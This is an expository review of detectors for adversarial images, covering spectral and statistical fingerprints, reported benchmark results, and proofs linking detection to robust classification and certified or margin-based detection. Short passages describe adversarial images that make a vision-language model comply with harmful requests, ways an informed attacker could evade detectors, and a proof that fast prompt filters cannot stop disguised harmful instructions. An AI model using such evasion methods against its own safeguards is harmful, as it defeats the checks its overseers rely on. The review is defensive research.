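If the M activations are independent, the average error of the estimate is ½√(π/M), which is 0.009 for 10,000 activations but 0.28 for ten. Late layers often have fewer activations, so their estimates are rougher, but Ma and colleagues expected clean and adversarial images to differ more there. They therefore used every layer and took the first 16 magnitudes from each, which gives 528 numbers for a 33-layer network. A support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary with the widest possible gap between two groups, then separates clean from adversarial images.

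Ma and colleagues also added a noisy copy of each clean image to the training data and labelled it as clean. The noise was about as large as an adversarial perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.996 against BIM and C&W, 0.994 against PGD and 0.969 against DeepFool. It was at least 0.993 on SVHN and on a small set of ImageNet photographs from eight classes, and at least 0.990 on 365 new photographs of the same eight classes from Baidu and Facebook. When Ma and colleagues trained the detector on BIM and tested it on CIFAR-10 images attacked with DeepFool, the AUROC fell to 0.878.

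The comparison with older detectors is less informative. The Mahalanobis detector performed at about chance in these tests, although its inventors had reported much better results on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues used a different network and did not estimate the detector's means and covariance from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, as its inventors had done. They also set the budget for BIM and PGD to 0.3, nearly ten times the common 8/255, which may have made these attacks easier to detect.

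The evidence that the classifier's output probabilities follow a generalized Gaussian is also weak. Ma and colleagues concluded that they do because a test found no significant difference, but a CIFAR-10 classifier gives only ten probabilities per image, too few to reveal most differences. The detector can work without this assumption, since it only needs the coefficients to differ between clean and adversarial images. Ma and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector, so it is unknown whether one could remove that difference.

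### Natural scene statistics

Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, looked at the pixels instead. Their detector, called NSS in the 2021 comparison of eight detectors, uses natural scene statistics, regularities that most photographs share and that engineers had already used to judge image quality.

The detector first normalises each pixel by its surroundings:

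Î(i, j) = (I(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + C),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in a seven-by-seven window around the pixel, with more weight on the centre, and C is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This removes most of the differences in brightness and contrast between parts of the image. In the example that Kherchouche and colleagues show, the normalised values of the clean photograph have a roughly Gaussian histogram, while those of its attacked versions clearly depart from it.

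A generalized Gaussian fitted to the normalised pixel values gives two numbers, the shape factor and the variance. The detector also multiplies each normalised pixel by its neighbour in four directions: horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals. In a smooth area, neighbours tend to have the same sign, so their product is positive. If two neighbours are 0.5 and 0.4, and a perturbation adds 0.6 to the first and subtracts 0.6 from the second, their product changes from 0.20 to −0.22. The products have an asymmetric distribution, so the fit for each direction needs four numbers: a mean, a shape factor, and separate variances for the left and right sides. The fingerprint therefore has 2 + 4 · 4 = 18 numbers.

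Kherchouche and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,000 clean images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, along with their PGD versions. It caught every FGSM and PGD image on all three datasets. It also caught every C&W image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 98% of them on Tiny-ImageNet. The false-positive rates were between 1.9% and 2.3%.

NSS did much worse in the 2021 comparison, which Fezza and Hamidouche co-wrote and which covered a wider range of attacks. On average, it caught fewer than half of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The near-perfect results evidently depended on the three attacks and their settings. For C&W, Kherchouche and colleagues had used confidence margins of 20 and 50, which make the perturbation larger.

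They also report a "white-box" test, but the attack was not designed to evade the detector by keeping the 18 statistics normal. Their system filters noise from flagged images, and the attack treated this filter as if it left the image unchanged.

### Spectra of images and feature maps

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole Fourier spectrum. The simplest version transforms each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image and passes all 3,072 magnitudes to a logistic regression. Another version uses the phases instead. Two more apply the transform to feature maps, usually from six layers. A feature map is the grid of activations that a filter in a convolutional layer produces.

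The table gives the detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 for attacks on a VGG-16 classifier. The first three attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.03. Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Magnitudes of the image | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.606 | 0.561 |
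| Magnitudes of feature maps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.777 |
| Phases of feature maps | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.933 |

The Fourier magnitudes of the image were almost enough to detect the three attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, but they barely helped against DeepFool and C&W, which minimise the perturbation. The phases of the image did little better than chance against all five attacks, with accuracies between 50.5% and 52.8%. In the feature maps, phases worked better than magnitudes against DeepFool and C&W. This advantage did not hold on CIFAR-100, where the phases had an AUROC of 0.840 against C&W, compared with 0.947 for the Mahalanobis detector.

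Minimal perturbations become easier to detect deeper in the network. Harder and colleagues detected DeepFool with an AUROC of 0.621 using magnitudes from the image and the first layer, and 0.948 using magnitudes from the last layers. This makes sense because even a tiny change to the image has to change the label by the end. Against BIM, the AUROC was already 0.975 with the image and the first layer.

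The detectors did not always transfer between attacks. A detector using the Fourier magnitudes of feature maps, trained on C&W and tested on DeepFool, had an AUROC of 0.331, worse than chance, although both attacks are designed to make small changes. A detector using the phases reached 0.909 in the same test. Harder and colleagues left open whether the detectors could resist attackers who know about them.

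### Are perturbations high-frequency?

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not high or low in general. Many researchers had assumed that the perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, meaning fine detail. The paper traces this belief to two observations: people don't notice the perturbations, and early defences that removed fine detail, by blurring images or compressing them as JPEG files, had some success. It calls the inference a fallacy and adds that the reverse experiment, blocking low frequencies, can't settle the question either, because low frequencies also carry much of the information about the correct label.

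*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) helps explain why the evidence looked contradictory. It reports that adversarial perturbations for ordinarily trained models are spread about evenly across frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so an even perturbation is much larger relative to the image at high ones. If an image has a magnitude of 1,000 at a low frequency and 1 at a high frequency, adding 1 to both changes the first by 0.1% and doubles the second. The clearest evidence for a detector may therefore be at high frequencies even if much of the perturbation lies elsewhere. Removing the high frequencies leaves the rest of the perturbation in place, which is why, according to the paper, JPEG compression should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack.

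The frequencies of an adversarial perturbation depend on the model as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations made against a model biased towards low frequencies were more concentrated at low frequencies than those made against an ordinary model. Attacks exploit the frequencies a model uses, and ordinary models use both low and high ones.

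*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which split an image into frequency bands while keeping track of where each pattern occurs. Its tests covered three datasets, four models, and the FGSM and PGD attacks. The perturbations lay mainly in the higher-frequency parts of the low-frequency bands. Splitting the bands further or using other kinds of wavelet did not completely separate the perturbation from the image.

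Harder and colleagues described adversarial attacks as a mid-frequency issue. They divided the spectrum into four bands and tried to detect BIM from each alone. The first and last bands gave AUROCs of 0.538 and 0.590, and the two middle bands gave 0.980 and 0.985. But they numbered the bands from 0 to 32, and a row of 32 pixels has no frequency above 16. If the numbers are positions in the transform, the upper half mirrors the lower half, as frequency 3 mirrored frequency 1 in the four-pixel row. The two middle bands would then contain nearly the same information, which would explain their almost identical scores. The middle positions hold the highest frequencies in the transform's standard order, and the lowest in the centred order common in plots. On this reading, the experiment shows that the signal is concentrated in part of the spectrum, but not that this part is the middle frequencies.

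### Larger images and smaller perturbations

Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, gave a small neural network the magnitudes and phases of the image and a map of local entropy, which measures how random the pixels around each point are. The summary of their results gives 99% accuracy against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and 50% against DeepFool and C&W on ImageNet. This comparison changes both the attack and the dataset, but the full results separate the two.

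| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet | 98.8% | 96.7% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

The type of attack made the larger difference. Moving to ImageNet hardly affected detection of FGSM but reduced detection of DeepFool and C&W to chance. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change per pixel. Relative to image brightness, the C&W perturbation was about 15 times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while the FGSM perturbation was a little over half as large. An attack that requires only a certain total change can spread it over more pixels in a larger image.

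For attacks that use a fixed budget per pixel, larger images can make detection easier. In *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz tested Fourier magnitudes on ImageNet photographs reduced to three sizes, with a budget of 8/255. The AUROC against PGD rose from 0.795 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.891 at 64 by 64 and 0.984 at 128 by 128. Because the budget applies to each pixel, a larger image contains more evidence of the attack. Against DeepFool, the AUROC was 0.500 at all three sizes.

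Magnitudes of feature maps helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Against DeepFool, the AUROC was 0.937 on CIFAR-10 and 0.616 on full-size ImageNet photographs. Image size alone does not explain the gap, because the AUROC also fell from 0.612 to 0.494 when Lorenz kept the images at 32 by 32 pixels and increased the number of classes from 50 to 250. When a network has many classes, a small perturbation may be enough to switch its prediction from one class to a similar one.

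Attackers can also use smaller perturbations. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) tested detection from an image's Fourier magnitudes against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with maximum perturbations from 8/255 down to 0.5/255.

| L∞ budget | CIFAR-10: attacks that fooled the classifier | CIFAR-10: share of these missed | ImageNet: attacks that fooled the classifier | ImageNet: share of these missed |
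|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 99.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% | 42.0% |

Reducing the budget to avoid detection makes an attacker fool the classifier less often on CIFAR-10, but hardly changes the success rate on ImageNet. There, a budget of 1/255, a single grey level, still fooled the classifier almost every time, and the detector missed 44% of the images. The last row is less realistic, because an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store half a grey level.

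In their summary, Lorenz and colleagues give a detection accuracy of 99.3% on ImageNet at 8/255, but this is the true-positive rate. They do not list false-positive rates, though they report an F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, of 0.871. If half the test images were clean, that implies a false-positive rate of about 29%. At 2/255, the same calculation gives about 67%, close to the true-positive rate of 72%. When the detector also used feature maps, the implied false-positive rate at 8/255 fell to about 5%.

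AutoAttack includes one attack, FAB, that looks for a minimal perturbation. Against FAB alone, the image-based detector had an F1 score of 0.60 on both datasets. On a test set that is half adversarial, flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.67.

### FeatureLens

In December 2025, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, returned to a short fingerprint that needs only the image. Their 51 features fall into four groups:

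- Nine describe the Fourier spectrum. Three give the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies, and two more describe the high-frequency part. The others are the spectrum's entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast.
- Thirty-nine describe gradients, here meaning how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. They include a 36-part histogram of the directions of these changes.
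- Two describe the density of edges and the strength of textures.
- One uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic from the batch tests of 2017, to measure how far the image departs from a reference set of normal images.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a spectrum is spread. It is usually defined as −Σ pⱼ · ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the total at frequency j. If the shares are computed from magnitudes, the flat row of four pixels from the beginning has an entropy of 0, because all of its magnitude is at frequency 0. The row (11, 9, 11, 9) has shares of 40/44 and 4/44 and an entropy of about 0.3. Skewness measures asymmetry and is the third central moment divided by the cubed standard deviation. The kurtosis of a spectrum is high if a few frequencies are much stronger than the rest, and it tends to fall when a perturbation strengthens the weak ones.

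Yang and colleagues passed the features to three small classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They report accuracies of 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they differed. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. The lowest accuracy came from the neural network trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet. The researchers say they used DAmageNet only for testing, but their tables also include detectors trained on it.

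The most influential features in XGBoost included the share of energy at middle frequencies, the spectral entropy and one part of the gradient histogram. Reducing the fingerprint to 37 features lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

The detector also caught images designed to make a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 86.8% for perturbations limited to 16/255, 94.8% for those limited to 64/255 and 98.2% for those without a limit. Even the smallest of these limits is twice the usual one for classifiers, and the trend again suggests that smaller perturbations would be harder to detect.

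Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them in the space of the 51 features. The proof places a boundary halfway between one clean image and its adversarial version, which is possible for any two different points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, because it does not have the clean original of a suspicious image. The proof does not show that such a boundary exists, so the experiments are the only real support for the method.

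Those experiments report that XGBoost detected C&W attacks with 99.7% accuracy. The larger fingerprints of Shah and colleagues and of Harder and colleagues failed against C&W when they used only the image. The attack settings may explain some of the gap. A difference in how the clean and adversarial images were resized or saved would also produce very high scores, because both operations affect spectra and gradients. The result needs an independent test in which both groups of images are processed identically.

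### Harmless changes and deliberate evasion

In practice, clean images vary in ways that also affect these statistics. Cameras add noise in poor light, websites compress photographs, and apps resize them. Of the four main detectors, only the Benford–Fourier one was also trained on noisy images labelled as clean. Researchers had used Benford–Fourier coefficients in 2014 to detect JPEG compression. They computed the coefficients from the image rather than from activations, but their work shows that the statistic can respond to a harmless operation.

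A change in the kind of picture alone can disrupt a spectral detector. Lorenz trained one on AutoAttack images from CIFAR-10 and tested it on celebrity portraits of the same size. It caught every attack, but its AUROC was only 0.557, so it must have flagged at least 44% of clean images to do so. Lorenz counts the absence of missed attacks as a sign of successful transfer.

None of the four main detectors was tested by its inventors against an attacker who knew how it worked. Some of them use only the image, so an attacker could compute their scores without access to the protected network. The simplest version of SpectralDefense scores an image by a weighted sum of its Fourier magnitudes. This sum has a usable gradient almost everywhere, so an attacker could add it to the objective of the C&W attack, as Carlini and Wagner did with other detectors in 2017. XGBoost has no usable gradient because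 the output of its decision trees changes in steps. An attacker could still train a small neural network on the same 51 features, fool that network, and check whether the resulting images also fool XGBoost.

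## Proofs about what detection can achieve, 2021–2026

The evidence for the detectors described so far comes from experiments, which cover only the attacks researchers have tried. A proof can cover every attack within a perturbation budget, including ones not yet invented. Some of the proofs below link detection to other hard problems, which limits what we can expect detectors to do. Others show that a particular detector misses no attack within its budget.

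### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that one can build a robust classifier from any robust detector. He treated the model and its detector as one system D, which either returns a label or refuses. D is robust on a clean image x with correct label y if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either returns y or refuses. The requirement to label x correctly excludes a system that refuses everything.

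From D, Tramèr built a classifier C that never refuses and withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, C works as follows:

1. Run D on x̂. If D returns a label, return that label.
2. If D refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and return the label D gives it.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. The search in step 2 can find an image that D accepts, because D accepts x itself, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. Within that distance of x, D either returns the correct label y or refuses. Since D accepted x′, its label is y. The same reasoning covers step 1. Therefore, if D is robust on 90% of images at a distance of 8/255, C classifies at least 90% correctly under any attack of up to 4/255.

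Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two bits flip, the receiver can tell that an error occurred, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can recover the message by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer, but only if just one bit flipped.

Tramèr also proved the converse. From a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for distance ε by refusing any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepts an image x̂ at distance ε from x. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. It has the same label as x̂, because the detector accepted x̂, and the same label as x, because the classifier is robust at ε/2. So the label of x̂ is correct. With unlimited computation, the option to refuse would therefore double the perturbation distance that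 can be tolerated. However, this detector accepts only those clean images on which the classifier is robust.

### What the search costs

The search in step 2 may take an infeasible amount of time, because the set of images that a neural network accepts has no simple shape. Fast and robust detection may therefore be possible for a task where fast and robust classification is not. The theorem also doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered images, which suggests that robust classifiers can exist.

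Tramèr nevertheless thought that even an impractically slow robust classifier would be surprising. C needs no training data beyond what D used, and the evidence suggested that robust classifiers were limited by a lack of data rather than computation. Other researchers had proved that, for one synthetic task, robustness requires more data regardless of computation. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models can also reach 100% accuracy under attack on their training images but do much worse on new ones. Tramèr acknowledged that this evidence doesn't settle the question.

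Later theory makes this premise less secure. C does all its extra work after the input arrives, and *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that on some tasks a defence that computes more after seeing the input is stronger than any defence that fixes its model in advance. These tasks were designed for the proof, and each question in them can have many valid answers, so the result doesn't show that extra computation would help to classify photographs.

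### Twelve of fourteen claims

The theorem gives reviewers a quick check. They can compare a detector's claimed robustness at ε with the best known classifiers at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − FPR − FNR − classifier error,

where FNR is the share of attacks missed and the last term is the error on clean images. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for example, had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4.0. The best classifier reached 10% at a distance of 2.0.

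| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the claims | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
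| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, although the gap ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The claims were probably wrong, since most of the inventors had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks. One MNIST claim should have looked suspicious even without a theorem, because its L2 budget of 8.9 exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8 and stay within that budget.

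A detector that passes the check may still fail. The noise test was one of the two that passed, but Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it with an informed attack in 2020.

### Refusals of slightly altered images

Tramèr's definition counts it as an error to refuse a clean image but not to refuse a nearly identical one. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading this can be in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. A system called CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's measure, against L∞ changes of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 could make CCAT refuse. An attacker could use such changes to disrupt a service by making it refuse ordinary inputs.

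Chen and colleagues therefore count a refusal as an error if the change is smaller than αε, where α is a number between 0 and 1. For two classes, they proved that a system can achieve this stricter form of robustness if it is built on a classifier robust at distance

ε′ = max{(α + d)ε, (1 − d)ε},

where the system refuses everything within dε of the class boundary. With α = 0 and d = 0.5, this gives ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. If refusals of changes up to 0.2ε count as errors, the best choice is d = 0.4, and the classifier has to be robust at 0.6ε. The advantage of being able to refuse shrinks as α grows and disappears at α = 1, when every refusal within the budget is an error.

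### Guaranteed detection

A certified detector is proven to flag every successful attack within a stated budget. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) described an early version, which flags an input unless it can prove that no change within the budget ε would alter the label. It can't miss a successful attack within that budget, because the original image is within ε of the attacked one and has a different label.

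The proof requires a bound on everything the network could output for images within ε. Wong and Kolter replaced each unit's non-linear function with a simpler region that contains it. A common unit outputs max(0, v) for an input v. If v can range from −1 to 1, their region allows any output from max(0, v) up to (v + 1)/2. At v = 0 the region includes 0.5, although the true output is 0. The simpler region makes the calculation manageable, but the effect of the extra outputs it allows adds up over the layers, and the detector then flags inputs whose classification no attack could change.

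Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained the classifier and detector together by adding an "abstain" class. According to Tramèr, their method guaranteed a correct label or an abstention for 37% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 8/255, while the best certified classifier guaranteed a correct label for 39% at half that budget. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. These certified results closely match the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, used several abstain classes. This improved the trade-off between ordinary and guaranteed accuracy once they had adjusted the training so that the network used all of the abstain classes.

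### Why an attacked image has a small margin

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues derived a guarantee from the classifier's margin, the difference between its highest and second-highest logits. The argument assumes that the outputs can't change faster than some constant L, called a Lipschitz constant:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b,

where f gives the list of logits and both norms are L2. Let x be a clean image labelled "dog", x̂ = x + δ an attacked version labelled "cat", and q(x) and q(x̂) their margins.

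- At x, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by at least q(x). At x̂, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by at least q(x̂). Between the two images, the gap (cat minus dog) therefore rises by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
- If two numbers change by amounts u and v, their difference changes by at most √2 · √(u² + v²). The two logits are part of the full output, which moves by at most L‖δ‖, so the gap can rise by at most √2 · L‖δ‖.

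Together these give

q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖ − q(x).

The detector has no access to x, but q(x) can't be negative and ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Every successful attack within that limit therefore has a margin of at most √2 · Lε, so rejecting all inputs with margins up to that value catches all such attacks, however the attacker found them.

If L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. If the clean dog photograph has logits of 2.0 for dog and 1.7 for cat, its margin is 0.3, and no attack within the budget can make "cat" win by more than 0.41. The detector therefore rejects every attack within the budget that makes "cat" win, but it also rejects the unaltered photograph. A photograph with a margin of 1.8 passes, and no attack within the budget can change its label.

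In general, an image that someone could attack within the budget has a small margin, so the detector rejects it even if nobody has altered it. The rule therefore tests for fragility rather than tampering, and it accepts only images on which the classifier is already provably stable.

### Known and estimated constants

The full guarantee requires an L that is valid for all inputs. Some architectures provide one, such as SortNet, which keeps L at 1. On SortNet with CIFAR-10, the margin rule caught every attack and wrongly refused 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared it with refusing any input whose SortNet certified radius is below ε, which gave refusal rates of 22%, 59% and 86%. In their notation, however, the certified radius is q/(√2 · L), so the two rules should be identical. The difference probably comes from how they calculated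 the radius rather than from the new argument.

For ordinary networks, the known bounds on L are too large to use. If each of 16 layers could double the distance between two inputs, the bound on L for the whole network would be 65,536. At ε = 0.1, the threshold would then be above 9,000, and the detector would refuse every input.

Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input z instead. Their simpler detector runs its own ten-step attack from z and obtains an image z′ within ε. It then calculates

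L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

and flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ε. Both margins refer to z's label, so q(z′) is negative if another class has overtaken it. Substituting L′ into the condition turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the whole rule reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector flags an input if its own attack can change the label. This is Wong and Kolter's test with an attack in place of the proof, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no label change is possible.

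A refined version also moves from z to a nearby image with a larger margin and uses both images in the estimate. The table gives this version's results, except on SortNet, where the constant was known.

| Classifier and images | L2 budget ε | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Attacks with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 (known L) | 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
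| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| VGG16 after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | Not given |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

The attacks were BIM, except in the adversarial training row, where they were PGD. On the ordinary VGG16, the refined detector also detected at least 99.8% of FGSM and C&W images.

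Adversarial training cut the false positives at ε = 0.5 by about two thirds because it moves clean images further from the class boundaries. The 93.6% false positive rate without it is unsurprising, since Roth and colleagues had measured a mean L2 distance of only 0.27 between natural CIFAR-10 images and the nearest class boundary, so an attack at ε = 0.5 can reach most natural images. The ViT-B/16 result at ε = 0.1 compares well with A²D, an earlier detector that also attacks the input and measures how much change the attack needs. A²D caught 89.5% of the attacks and flagged 11.2% of clean images.

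Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection:

- Full certification, when L is known. Every successful attack within the budget is covered.
- Conditional certification, when the estimate L′ is at least as large as the constant that the proof requires for that particular pair of clean and attacked images. Across both versions of the detector, this covered 62% to 83% of attacks on the CIFAR-10 VGG16.
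- Empirical protection, for attacks that the detector caught without meeting this condition.

The conditional certificate is much weaker than a full certificate, which covers all attacks within the budget, including untested ones. The conditional certificate covers only attacks that the researchers have already carried out, and checking it requires the clean original input, which the operator of a running system doesn't have.

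In an informed attack, Zhang and colleagues searched for images with the largest possible margin for the wrong class. The certified share on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 31%, although the detectors still rejected every image. Running more attacks from each input raised L′ and restored the certified share to at least 67%. In the tests without an informed attacker, the extra attacks raised the false-positive rate by up to 7.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempts fooled the classifier and evaded the simpler detector, compared with up to 0.9% for the refined one.

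A more dangerous attacker might look for a misclassified image from which the detector's ten-step search fails to find a label change. Such a change always exists, since the original image is within ε and gets a different label, but the search can miss it. Attacks on other defences have failed for similar reasons, as when very large logits left PGD without usable gradients. The informed attack in these tests didn't directly try to make the detector's search fail.

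### Missed attacks and false alarms

A guarantee against missed attacks does not limit false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues accept because refused inputs go to a fallback. They describe an earlier method, the Certifiable Taboo Trap, as guaranteeing instead that every input it flags is adversarial. However, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, who introduced that method in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), claimed guaranteed detection for certain L∞ perturbation sizes under an assumption. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used L2 attacks, the method neither avoided all false positives nor caught every attack. Its stricter version flagged 3.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and caught 16.6% of PGD images at a budget of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' refined detector caught all of those PGD images, also with 3.0% false positives.

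An operator has to know what clean traffic looks like to guarantee few false alarms, and how large a change attackers will make to guarantee that no attack gets through. Even the best false-positive rate in the table, 3.6%, would mean about 36,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 100 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs.

### How large the certified changes are

The budgets are small. An L2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change about 650 colour values by one grey level each. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by one grey level gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, fifteen times the budget at which ViT-B/16 had 3.6% false positives. Yet Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack fooled an ImageNet classifier 99.9% of the time with changes of at most one grey level. Within the budget of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues' own attacks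 changed the label of only 4.7% to 14.1% of ImageNet images.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, the C&W attack needed a mean L2 distance of 0.169 to fool an unprotected network. A budget of 0.3 would cover many such attacks, but at that budget the refined detector flagged 75.8% of clean images on the ordinary VGG16. The method works even less well for L∞ budgets, flagging 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may exceed the budget and that the detector will then miss some attacks.

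### Patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the change exceeds any small-norm budget. Tramèr's reduction doesn't extend to this case because it relies on the triangle inequality, which fails for patch size. If x̂ differs from x within one small square, and x′ differs from x̂ within another, then x′ may differ from x in both squares.

Certified detectors for patches usually classify several copies of an image, each with a blank mask in a different position. Any patch of the assumed size is completely hidden in at least one copy. The detector flags the image if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image. Detection is guaranteed if every masked copy of the clean image gets the right label. When an attacker's patch makes the classifier mislabel the whole image, the copy that hides the patch is identical to a masked copy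 of the clean image, so it still gets the right label and the detector flags the attack.

The proof fails for images with a masked copy that gets a wrong label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* with HiCert, which also flags an image if any masked copy has low confidence. HiCert certifies a clean image if every masked copy either gets the right label or has low confidence. If an attack changes the image's label, the masked copy that hides the patch still either gets the right label or has low confidence, and HiCert flags the image in both cases.

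On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, HiCert reduced the gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 to 0.1 percentage points. HiCert certifies an image that has a wrongly labelled, low-confidence copy but flags it even when nobody has attacked it, so the small gap doesn't mean that HiCert answers nearly all clean images.

### Limits set by computation

The attacker's and defender's computing power also affects what detection can achieve. Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack, which is a single procedure whose inputs fool every defender below a certain size and aren't flagged noticeably more often than natural inputs. The winning side needs roughly the square of the other side's resources, for example 10¹² operations against 10⁶. The theorem doesn't determine which exists for a given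 task. For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, they constructed a case in which neither exists when the gap in resources is slightly smaller than quadratic.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a more direct result for language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under cryptographic assumptions, some models can't be protected by any filter that screens prompts before they reach the model and runs much faster than the model. An attacker can disguise a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks innocent to the filter, because recovering the instruction takes a long computation that the model can carry out and the filter can't.

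The proof shows that such models exist, but Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and describe its behaviour as contrived. It doesn't establish how well filters work on the models people use now, or on attacks that don't require lengthy decoding. It also applies only to filters without full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out detectors that read the model's activations while it processes the prompt.

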